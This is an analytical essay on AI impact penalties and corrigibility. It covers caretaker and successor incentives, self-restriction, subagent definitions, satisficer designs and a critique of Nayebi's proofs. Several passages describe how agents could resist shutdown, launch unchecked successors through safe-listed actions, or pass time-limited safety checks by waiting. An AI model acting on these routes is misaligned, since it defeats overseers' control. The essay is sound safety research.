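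The penalty that leads the agent to put the vase back is small. In the baseline the vase is already broken, while an agent with an intact vase needs a few steps to break it. States with a broken vase therefore take slightly longer to reach, and with discounting, this delay counts as a loss. Without discounting, and with a penalty on losses only, the agent did not put the vase back, because it could still break it at any time and so had lost no options. When the penalty also covered gains, the agent put the vase back with or without discounting.

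The paperclip agent is in the same position after its evening deadline. Its main goal no longer protects the ten clips, so it has a reason to straighten them and wind the wire back onto the spool, even if it first has to get them back from somebody who has used them to fasten papers. In a much worse case, an agent that had cured a disease would have a reason to return the death rate to its old level.

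A caretaker for this baseline has a limited job, because changes that would have happened anyway do not count as impact. But the first agent's effects spread as people respond to them, and a caretaker that also sought the lowest possible impact would try to correct those effects however far they spread. In the extreme, it could send machines to other galaxies to correct tiny disturbances.

### Holding the world still

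A starting-state baseline gives the caretaker far more to do, because every change counts as a deviation, whoever or whatever causes it. Blocking changes made by other people or by nature is called interference. In the sushi restaurant example from Krakovna and colleagues, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and taking the customer's dish off the belt on the way adds no steps. Both routes score the same on the task, so the agent chooses between them by the impact penalty, as the satisfied agent does.

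An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, meaning it usually left the dish alone. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored 0 when the baseline was the starting state. A cruder penalty for losing the ability to return to the starting state did not cause interference, but only because the penalty was at its maximum whatever the agent did.

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) found interference on a larger scale. SafeLife is the grid of living cells in which researchers later tested attainable utility preservation. In this first version, the test boards measured 26 by 26 squares, and the agent had to either remove red cells or build patterns on blue squares. Some boards had spawners, which create yellow living cells at random. Green patterns had nothing to do with the task.

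During training, the agent lost λ points for every cell that changed from its starting state and got them back if it restored the cell. The penalty did not apply to the agent's own square or its goals. Wainwright and Eckersley chose this penalty partly because it needs no simulation of the world, and did not expect it to work well on boards that change by themselves. They tested the trained agents on 100 boards of each type, with ten runs per board. To score side effects, they compared the patterns after the agent had acted with those that would have developed without it, on a scale from 0 (no disturbance) to 1 (the maximum). The table gives the average results for removing red cells on boards with spawners.

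| Penalty per cell (λ) | Share of task done | Steps taken | Disturbance of green patterns | Disturbance of yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Random variation alone produces a yellow score of about 0.1, so the agents without a penalty had barely affected the new growth. With λ at 0.5, agents still did most of the task but wiped out nearly all the yellow cells, because an empty square was closer to the starting state. On an otherwise empty part of the board, they preferred to destroy the spawners themselves. They also stayed almost until the 1,000-step limit. Wainwright and Eckersley note that large penalties early in each new board discouraged agents from moving on. With λ at 1.5, the agents did almost nothing.

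The effect was weaker when the task was to build patterns. The yellow score stayed near 0.1 until λ reached 1.5, when it rose to 0.27 and the agents completed only 3% of the task. The effect may have been stronger in the removal task because agents trained to remove red cells had already learned how to remove yellow ones. On boards without spawners, the penalty did reduce damage. In the removal task, for example, the green score fell from 0.27 with no penalty to 0.10 at λ = 2.

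In the later SafeLife experiments, attainable utility preservation prevented many side effects. It compared each action with waiting for one step, so newly spawned cells soon became part of the baseline and the agent had no standing reason to remove them. But the experiments scored only the green patterns, so they did not directly test whether the yellow ones survived.

If an agent in the real world had the starting-state penalty and could build helpers, s in the inequality above would include all the changes people keep making, such as planting trees, having children and moving furniture. Even a caretaker that took a lot to build would soon be worthwhile. The caretaker would also have a reason to resist being switched off, because the changes would start again as soon as it stopped. The agent would build this successor because the penalty was working as written, even if nobody mistook the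 successor for a harmless one and the penalty counted its actions.

### Binding a later self

Another motive is that an agent can lower its penalty by restricting its own future choices. In 2020 Armstrong described this as a conflict between an agent and its later self. An agent is time-inconsistent if its current preferences differ from those it will act on later. Such an agent may give something up to restrict its later choices, and an opponent can exploit the difference through repeated trades.

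In Armstrong's example, a robot gets a reward r for reaching a blue button eight moves away. It is penalised for changes in how quickly it could reach a red button, which starts seven moves away and has an auxiliary reward of p. Walking straight to the blue button takes the robot within three moves of the red one and then back out to seven. If the robot can block itself from moving south, towards the red button, it incurs a single penalty for the resulting delay. It can then walk past without further penalty because, whatever it did, it would have to wait for the block to end before it could reach the red button. The table uses a stepwise baseline with γ = 0.9, r = 2 and p = 1.

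| Plan | Discounted reward | Total penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight there | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Block south for 31 turns, then walk | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Block south for 12 turns, then walk | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.59 |

Armstrong considered only blocks of more than 30 turns, and the claim that these beat walking straight there does not hold for every discount factor. With γ at 0.95, the 31-turn block incurs a larger penalty than the direct walk. But a 12-turn block is enough for this layout, and it still incurs a smaller penalty than the direct walk.

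The same thing happens with an inaction or starting-state baseline, because the robot still has an incentive to ensure that it can't reach the red button any sooner than it could at the start.

Capping the main goal does not remove this motive. If a satisfied robot only has to reach the blue button within 40 turns, all three plans succeed, and it chooses the 12-turn block because that plan has the lowest penalty.

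The robot's later self would never have gone south anyway, since it has no interest in the red button. Armstrong attributed the inconsistency to measures that search over the agent's own possible actions. If a penalty depends only on the state of the world, the agent has no such reason to restrict itself, at least formally. But designers can describe the block either as a missing action or as a state in which moving south has no effect. Under the second description, the agent is technically consistent but behaves the same way.

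A robot that could not disable its own steering could build a successor to disable it, or to guard the route south. A more capable agent has a reason to build a more capable successor as a guard, because the agent's attainable utility includes whatever it could achieve by getting past the guard. A locked gate would stop a robot that can only move around a grid. An agent that could pick locks or talk its way past a guard would still have nearly all its attainable utility, so its penalty would hardly change. To lower the penalty, it would need a guard that it could not outwit.

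One commenter suggested that the problem disappears if something outside the agent calculates the penalty as if the agent had never restricted itself. The agent would then no longer benefit from deliberately restricting itself. However, the calculation would have to distinguish a deliberate restriction from a real loss of ability, such as a broken leg, even though a guard that the agent built is also a real obstacle.

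### Comparing only with the latest step

A stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to undo its earlier effects, so it has no reason to build a caretaker to do that. In Krakovna and colleagues' vase experiment, the agent left the rescued vase off the belt under every penalty they combined with this baseline. However, the baseline also creates the delegation loophole.

Idle rollouts close much of that loophole, but they create another motive for building a successor. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans return to the agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. In the rollout, the agent does nothing after opening the door, so the vase breaks, and the agent incurs the full penalty even if it intends to close the door.

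The agent can avoid the penalty by installing a machine that closes the door automatically. The machine keeps working in the rollout while the agent stands idle, so the simulated vase survives. A door-closer is harmless, but the same reasoning applies to any plan that needs tidying up afterwards, because the agent can avoid the penalty by building a machine to tidy up but not by intending to do it itself. For a complicated plan, that machine might have to be almost as capable as the agent. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans suggest that the rollout could follow the agent's current policy instead of assuming that it stays idle. The penalty would then take into account that the agent will close the door itself, but the simulation would rely on the agent's forecast of its own behaviour.

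### Which effects to undo

They also argue that offsetting is sometimes desirable, and that a good baseline would separate the desirable cases from the others. An agent that opens a door to go shopping should close it afterwards, because opening the door was only a means to the shopping. An agent that saves a vase on a conveyor belt should not undo that effect, because the vase survives as a consequence of completing the task, and its survival is usually why somebody wanted the task done. They call offsetting "still an unsolved problem" because existing baselines either permit both kinds or remove both.

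Their proposed solution uses a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would leave alone whatever follows from reaching its goal and could undo its other effects. This would be an improvement for the paperclip agent, which would leave the ten clips on the table because people's use of them follows from the goal. Plan B's machine and plan C's maximiser are both means of making the clips, so the agent would have a reason to switch them off afterwards. It would still have a reason to build a caretaker if it could not undo the effects of its means by itself. The method also needs an accurate causal graph and a clear goal state, and extending it to tasks that earn reward gradually is an open problem.

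Krakovna and other researchers proposed a different solution in 2020. It keeps the inaction baseline but rewards the agent for every state in which the task remains done, so an agent that put the vase back would lose this reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore harmful side effects in those states. Some tasks also have no state that marks their completion, and an agent that continues to earn reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being shut down.

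A cap weakens the last objection but doesn't remove it. Suppose the paperclip agent must keep ten clips on the table for a week with probability 0.95. A locked drawer might be enough, and the agent would gain nothing from further protection. If it had to keep them there for a thousand years, a locked drawer would not be enough, and building a successor to guard the clips might be the only plan that reached the threshold.

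### A level of impact that is good enough

Designers could instead cap the second goal, so that the agent gets its impact fairly low and then treats that as good enough. Arbital recommends this design, and SatisfIA, Heitzig's project on aspiration-based agents, takes a similar approach to goals in general.

If the limit on impact is 0.01, bending the wire by hand is good enough, because its impact is 0.001. A caretaker that reduced the impact to zero would not improve the score, so the agent has no reason to build one. But all plans below the limit tie. The next table shows the effect for three impact measures, using invented scores for bending the clips by hand (A), building a machine that stops at ten (B) and building a maximiser (C).

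| How the measure treats the maximiser | Scores of A, B and C | Choice with no limit | Choice with a limit of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything it does | 0.001, 0.002, 0.9 | A | A or B |
| Counts only a small part | 0.001, 0.002, 0.005 | A | A, B or C |
| Counts nothing a machine does | 0.001, 0, 0 | B or C | A, B or C |

With an accurate measure, the limit does little harm, because the agent may build plan B's machine but not the maximiser. In the last row the limit helps a little, because the agent no longer has a reason to prefer building a machine to doing the work itself. This supports Arbital's argument that a mild agent is less likely to break a flawed measure. In the middle row the limit makes things worse. The measure badly underestimates C's impact but still ranks it highest, so an agent that seeks the lowest impact avoids C, while one that accepts anything below 0.01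 may choose it.

The ties return because both goals now have caps. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans point out that a penalty's weight λ can be interpreted as enforcing an implied limit on impact. With the right λ, an agent that subtracts the penalty from its reward chooses the same plan as one that maximises reward within that limit. Such an agent still ranks the plans within the limit by reward, but the satisfied agent's reward is capped too, so it has no preference among plans that meet both standards.

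Uncertainty makes the limit harder to specify. An agent that must keep its impact below 0.01 can still try to become surer that it has done so, and a caretaker may help. Designers could stop this by requiring only a 95% chance of staying below the limit, as they did for the clips, but a plan with a 4% chance of releasing a maximiser would then qualify. A limit on average impact is stricter but still allows some plans that risk releasing a maximiser. If the maximiser's impact is 0.9, a 0.5% chance of releasing it adds only 0.0045 to the average, which can still stay below 0.01.

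The limit also has to be loose enough for a mild plan to meet. If the designers set it at 0.0005, bending the wire by hand exceeds it, and the agent again has a reason to build a caretaker to reduce its impact. The designers could add a third goal to choose among plans that tie on the first two, but plans could tie again if that goal were capped, and the agent would have another goal to pursue without limit if it weren't.

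## Rules that apply to successors directly

An impact penalty limits successors only through their effects, and it can give the agent a reason to build one. Designers might therefore want a separate rule about successors. The simplest would be a ban, under which the agent may bend wire but may not create another agent. To program this ban, designers would have to define what counts as another agent.

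### Corporations, memes and piles of rocks

In 2015 Armstrong thought this was almost impossible. *The subagent problem is really hard* lists cases where the answer is unclear. An AI could work through a corporation, an employee or a person it has seduced. A thousand pieces of code on different computers might amount to a subagent even if they communicate only occasionally. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be a work of art or a slow computer. A virulent meme could turn the whole population into the AI's subagents.

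A ban would have to specify which of these cases it covers. If it covered employees and corporations, the paperclip agent might not be able to order wire from a shop. If it covered only robots, the agent could still carry out plan C, building the paperclip maximiser, by sending a blueprint to an engineering firm.

The best definition of a subagent that Armstrong had found was a reactive intelligence that can plan. Suppose a meteor is heading for Earth. Without any planners, it will have an enormous effect on the future, but a capable planner would divert it and the effect would be small. So if an event has a much smaller effect than expected, that would be a sign that a planner is at work. Armstrong's objection is that an AI subject to this definition would program its subagents not to react in whatever way the definition describes. For example, a paperclip maximiser could ignore the meteor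 and keep making paperclips.

He also imagined that an alien agent on an asteroid would optimise the solar system if and only if it detected no subagent on Earth. The definition would then give the wrong answer whether or not Earth had a subagent, because the solar system would show signs of planning only when Earth had none.

One commenter thought it would be easier to ban only the creation of other superintelligences, and Armstrong asked how that could be done. Another suggested keeping the AI away from its own source code, perhaps by running it on specialised hardware. Armstrong agreed this was possible but called it one more thing that could fail. The AI might work out its own design by watching how it runs, and a world that has built one AI will have plenty of tools for building others. A third commenter suggested that the AI should ask permission before doing anything new, an idea that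 later became part of a formal proposal.

### A poor ally for a maximiser

A rule can avoid the definition by describing what the agent must not do for others. *Defining a limited satisficer* does this for a satisficer with a goal u. The satisficer should not effectively help a maximiser of u or effectively resist an agent trying to minimise u. An agent with an unrelated goal should gain little by trading with the satisficer or converting it to that goal, and should learn little about the future from the satisficer's existence.

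Plan C breaks the condition about help, because building a paperclip maximiser helps it more than almost anything else could, whether it is a robot or a corporation. But the condition depends on what counts as "effectively" helping. Bending ten clips by hand also helps a paperclip maximiser, since it then has ten fewer to make, so the designers still have to decide how much help is too much.

The condition about resistance deals with a different danger. A commenter pointed out that a satisficer with a fixed threshold would use everything it had against an opponent who threatened to push it below that threshold. Armstrong replied that he wanted to avoid this behaviour. He suggested testing the agent by offering it imaginary destructive powers that take no effort to use and seeing whether it would kill everyone. This would be a good test of a bare satisficer, because its goal gives it no reason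 to refuse.

In *Creating a satisficer*, Armstrong (2015) tried to produce such an agent by making two maximisers agree on its design. One, the designer, maximises u − v, where v is some other goal, and can act on the world only by writing the satisficer's program. The other, the verifier, maximises εu + v, where ε is a small number, and can only decide whether to veto the program. Both score higher when u rises, but a rise in v raises the verifier's score and lowers the designer's.

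In the following example, with invented numbers, u is the satisfied agent's capped score for paperclips, v is a score for postage stamps, and ε is 0.001.

| Program | Change in u | Change in v | Designer's gain | Verifier's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bends ten clips by hand | +0.95 | −0.0001 | 0.9501 | 0.00085 |
| Builds a paperclip maximiser | +0.95 | −0.5 | 1.45 | −0.49905 |
| Builds a stamp maximiser that also makes ten clips | +0.95 | +0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50095 |

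The designer would like to build the paperclip maximiser, but the verifier would veto it because it uses up the metal and paper that stamps need. The designer would never propose the stamp maximiser, which the verifier would like best, so they settle on bending the clips by hand. The designer does not know what v is when it writes the program, so it has to avoid affecting almost every possible v. Armstrong hoped this arrangement, which makes no reference to successors, would work as a general limit on impact.

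Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the method was safe. If none of the possible goals v resembled human values, a satisficer could destroy what people care about without changing the expected value of any v. For example, if the goals left out people's mental lives, it might lobotomise everyone without affecting any of those expected values. Armstrong answered that people get in the way of almost any maximiser, so lobotomising them would make v easier to maximise and therefore change its expected value. He wanted the method to detect this impact without having to define lobotomising.

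Taylor accepted that reply but described a way to keep the expected values fixed while losing everything else. The satisficer holds a lottery and lets the winner take over the world. For each v, the lottery includes one agent that maximises v and one that minimises it, and the satisficer adjusts their chances until the expected value of v is what it would have been without the lottery. Suppose the stamp score would otherwise average 0.5, and is 1 if a stamp maximiser runs the world and 0 if a stamp minimiser does. A fair coin toss between the two also gives an average of 0.5, so neither the designer nor the verifier loses anything, but the satisficer has built an unlimited optimiser whichever way the coin lands.

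With thousands of possible goals, the chances are harder to balance, because each goal's average also depends on how it fares when another goal wins. Taylor avoids much of this difficulty by assuming that a single agent would eventually run the world in any case, so the default future is already something like a lottery. Her construction and the gamble that kept a doubly bounded satisficer's average at ten clips exploit the same weakness, which is that an average can stay exactly the same even when every possible outcome is extreme.

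### Five goals in order of priority

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi includes successors among the things the agent's goals must control. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. The five-part definition comes from a 2015 paper by Soares, Armstrong and two others. The agent must shut down when asked, must not stop people from asking, and must not cause its own shutdown. Any successors it builds must also respect shutdown commands. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its ordinary goal.

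Nayebi gives the agent five goals, each with its own score in every round:

| Rank | Goal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for a person's approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
| 2 | Access to the off switch | 0, minus any change in the predicted chance that the switch works |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 |
| 4 | Low impact | 0, minus the average change in a set of auxiliary scores |
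| 5 | The task | Between −B and B |

The fourth goal adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent that is unsure what state the world is in. The agent adds up the five scores after multiplying each by a weight, α₁ to α₅, with α₁ the largest. A weighted sum can imitate a strict ranking if every score has a limit and the weights are far enough apart. Nayebi requires

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

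α₄ × c > 2Bα₅

where c is the smallest impact penalty above zero that can occur. The last condition compares low impact with the task. The task score can improve by at most 2B, from −B to B, so even the smallest penalty must outweigh the largest possible gain on the task. If B is 1 and the smallest penalty is 0.001, then α₄ has to be more than 2,000 times α₅.

Ranking low impact above the task helps in the most dangerous case, when building the maximiser is the satisfied agent's only plan that reaches 0.95. An agent with this ranking doesn't make the clips, as long as its impact measure registers the maximiser.

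The drawback is that the agent may also give up on almost everything else. Bending the wire has a small impact, and a strict ranking puts doing nothing above any impact. The proof assumes that the agent always has some option with no impact penalty. In a version published in February 2026, Nayebi suggests rounding the penalty up to the next step on a coarse scale, which raises c, or ignoring any impact below a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001, the agent could bend its ten clips.

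### What a successor inherits

The agent in this framework chooses from a list of commands, which may include moving, writing and spawn(θ). The spawn(θ) command starts a new agent, and θ describes how that agent behaves. θ can be source code, the weights of a neural network or a prompt. The framework's description of the world lists every running subagent.

Nayebi places two requirements on the new agents. The first, part of the definition of corrigibility over several rounds, is that every spawned subagent must shut down on request, not interfere with the switch, and spawn only subagents that do the same. This would not rule out plan C, because a paperclip maximiser could meet all three conditions and still turn the world into clips until somebody told it to stop.

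The second requirement is much stronger. It makes the spawn command copy all five of the parent's goals into the new agent, including low impact and the limited task reward, so the command cannot produce a paperclip maximiser. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), a set of slides from a conference talk, bases its guarantee of corrigible successors on this inheritance and on the low-impact goal, which is meant to keep the agent's set of values unchanged.

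Copying would protect people from the satisfied agent too. If the paperclip agent could create other agents only by copying its own pair of goals, all its successors would want a 0.95 probability of ten clips and as little impact as possible. This would be true even if its impact measure ignored successors. But a paperclip maximiser under the same rule would produce more paperclip maximisers. The rule therefore works wherever low impact ranks among the parent's goals, as long as those goals are safe to pass on.

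To see how much the low-impact goal contributes, suppose the spawn command could start any agent. The 2026 version gives two examples of auxiliary scores. One is the highest probability that something outside the agent could switch it off within a set number of steps, which Nayebi assumes is 1. The other records whether the agent's own goals and weights are unchanged. A maximiser that had just started on another computer would change neither score, so launching it would incur no penalty. Nayebi also suggests scores for the agent's sensors, privileges and budget, which might change if the new machine used up money or needed special access.

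The two versions also use different baselines. In the 2025 version, the agent compares the scores it expects after its move with the current ones, as if nothing would otherwise change. A running maximiser would add to the penalty in every later round in which it changed a score, but so would anyone else who changed one. The 2026 version uses a stepwise inaction baseline, so the agent is not penalised for other people's changes. However, this brings back that baseline's usual loophole for a maximiser that is already running, which the rule about copying then has to close.

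That rule applies only to the spawn command, and labelling a command this way presupposes a definition of a subagent. In Armstrong's borderline cases, the agent would not use it. The agent could use the ordinary commands for moving and writing to contact an engineering firm, hire an employee or start a rumour. It could also write a program to a disk for someone else to run, and neither this program nor the other successors would inherit anything.

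The deference goal gives some protection here, because the agent has to wait for approval before it does any of these things. But this only works if the person approving the action recognises that a script or a letter will lead to a new agent. The truthfulness goal doesn't cover omissions, and Nayebi acknowledges that a true message can leave out something crucial. The framework relies on the low-impact goal to prevent this. Nayebi also plans to let a practical version skip approval for actions on a safe list, since constant requests would annoy users. The planned prototype is a coding and web agent, which may run programs all day. If running a program were on the safe list, the agent could launch a successor without approval.

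Copying the goals raises a further problem when there are many copies. If each agent may ignore impacts below 0.001, a thousand copies could each stay within the limit but together have a thousand times the impact allowed to one. The designers would need to divide one allowance among all the copies, which again requires knowing which agents belong to the group.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) approaches corrigibility differently but makes a similar assumption about successors. It first lets the agent refuse any change to its goal without penalty, so the agent has no reason to block requests in ways that take more effort. Whether the agent accepts or refuses, it then receives the reward it would have expected from refusing, plus a small bonus if it accepts. In a small grid where passing a certain tile may trigger a shutdown request, the agent's best plan is to walk straight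 to the target and accept any request, instead of making a detour to disable the signal.

Hudson argues that designers can't list every way of blocking a shutdown signal and should therefore remove the motive for all of them. For successors, however, Hudson's definition of "recursive corrigibility" assumes a known set of actions that create agents without this property. Compiling that set would mean solving Armstrong's problem. The method also works for nearly any goal, so a successor that passed the test could still be a paperclip maximiser that accepts correction.

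### How far ahead the proof can look

*The Oversight Game* (2025) describes Nayebi's framework as provably satisfying the criteria for corrigibility. The conditions are fairly easy to meet for a single round, but an agent that builds successors acts over many rounds, and the theorem for that case has a much stricter condition.

Theorem 3 allows for errors in the agent's learned scores and for planning that falls short of the best plan. It limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or incurs an impact penalty. It sets no such limit for spawning an unsafe successor. The theorem assumes that successors inherit the five goals, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely that inheritance is to fail.

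The proof corrects one mistake at a time. If the agent acts without approval in some round, replacing that action with waiting raises its score for the round by at least a certain margin, provided that waiting is better by the weights. The other mistakes have margins of their own:

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ (acting without approval)

Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ (lying)

Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅ (having an impact)

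But the correction may also change what happens in later rounds. In the worst case, it lowers the score in every later round by 2B_max, where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ is the largest score the weights allow. With a discount factor γ, these losses add up to 2B_maxγ/(1 − γ), and each margin must exceed this total.

No choice of weights can satisfy that condition unless γ is very small. The penalty can be at most 1, so Δ₃ is less than α₄. The first three weights are all larger than α₄, so B_max is more than 4α₄. The condition on Δ₃ therefore requires

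α₄ > 8α₄γ/(1− γ)

which means that γ must be below 1/9. Taking all three margins together lowers the limit to 1/11, because α₁ then has to be about twice α₄, which makes B_max at least five times α₄.

In the appendix, Nayebi says that when c is 1, suitable weights exist whenever γ is below 1/3. That figure comes from raising α₄ and counting only its own contribution to B_max. But the higher-ranked weights must stay above α₄, so they rise with it. Smaller penalties make the limit stricter still. If the smallest possible penalty is 0.001, the condition on Δ₃ alone requires γ to be below 1/8,001.

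For larger values of γ, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards so that every round's score stays between −M and M. This cannot raise the limit on γ beyond 1/2, because correcting a mistake then gains at most 2M, while the possible later loss is 2Mγ/(1 − γ), which is at least 2M once γ reaches 1/2. The paper also mentions widening the gaps between weights as γ approaches 1, but wider gaps increase B_max as well as the margins.

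An agent with γ at 1/11 is extremely short-sighted. All later rounds together count for only a tenth as much as the current one. The experiments with the box and the puddles used a γ of 0.95, at which each margin would have to be more than 38 times B_max. Short-sightedness matters especially for successors because most of the harm in plan C comes late. At 1/11, a penalty ten rounds away counts for less than one ten-billionth of its full value. So even if the impact measure counted everything a successor did, the penalty would hardly affect the choices of an agent that met the theorem's condition.

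The theorem's limit on the probability of failure also becomes weaker with every round. It is the product of the total error, a constant that depends on the margins, and the factor

C = 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹

where T is the number of rounds. The factor arises because a mistake in a late round barely affects the discounted total, so small errors in the agent's goals or planning are enough to permit it. The next table takes γ as 0.05 and uses weights of 2.2, 1.2, 1.1, 1 and 0.01, which satisfy all the conditions when B and c are 1. The last column gives the total error at which the limit reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out.

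| Rounds | Factor C | Error at which the limit reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 421 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 168,421 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 5.4 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |

If the paperclip agent asks for approval before bending each clip, it needs ten rounds, and its learned goals and planning together must be accurate to about three parts in ten trillion. A small γ satisfies the theorem's condition on the margins but makes the factor enormous. A γ near 1 keeps the factor small but fails the condition. At 0.95, for example, the factor for ten rounds would be only about 13, but the theorem would not apply.

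The theorem gives only an upper limit on the probability that an agent with these goals would fail, and a limit of 100% leaves the real probability unknown. If both errors were exactly zero, the limit would be zero for any number of rounds. One step of the proof needs a small repair, because it first subtracts the whole possible later loss and then treats that loss as proportional to the probability of a mistake. The second treatment is correct, since later rounds change only if the agent would have made the mistake.

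The rest of the theorem is weaker. It limits the chance that an imaginary meter, running from 0 for full human control to 1, passes a level λ to exp(−λ²/2T). Over ten rounds (T = 10), that limit is never below 95%. The theorem also guarantees a net benefit to people, but only if the lowest task score in safe play is at least B, the highest score possible. The lowest score must then equal B, and the formula for the permitted error gives zero.

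The February 2026 version keeps the theorem and the rule about spawning. In it, Nayebi describes the results as a guide to what designers should estimate, not a ready-made solution for current language models. The bound of 1/11 comes from assuming the worst in every later round, which would not necessarily happen. A different proof might allow a more far-sighted agent, for example by showing that correcting a mistake usually leaves later rounds no worse.

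### Checking a successor before launch

Instead of copying its own goals, the agent could write any successor it liked and check it before switching it on. Nayebi proves that no method can make this check reliably for every possible agent. The proof uses Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program, one can build an agent that runs it and does something forbidden only if the program stops. A method that could tell whether every such agent would misbehave could also tell whether every program would stop, which is impossible.

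Nayebi is mainly concerned with an attacker who overwrites the agent's goals, but the result also applies to a successor with arbitrary code. It explains why the framework copies goals instead of inspecting them. However, the result concerns checking all possible agents, and many particular agents are easy to check. For example, a machine that bends ten pieces of wire and then cuts its own power supply will certainly stop. The agent could refuse to launch anything it could not prove safe, which might allow plan B and exclude plan C. This rule would also exclude many harmless machines that are hard to analyse.

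Designers can also check behaviour over a limited time. Nayebi shows that a computer can simulate the agent repeatedly for a fixed number of steps and estimate how often it breaks the rules. The definition of safety requires this probability to be exactly zero, but the test in the proof passes any agent whose estimated probability is below a quarter, so an agent with a one-in-ten chance of doing something catastrophic would usually pass. Designers could lower the threshold, but they would need many more simulations, and no finite number of simulations could distinguish a very small probability from zero.

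The time limit is harder to repair. Nayebi has in mind checks about as long as current safety tests of language models, which run to thousands of tokens (short pieces of text). A successor that bends ten clips and then waits until the check is over will pass, whatever it does next, because the probability being checked is exactly zero.
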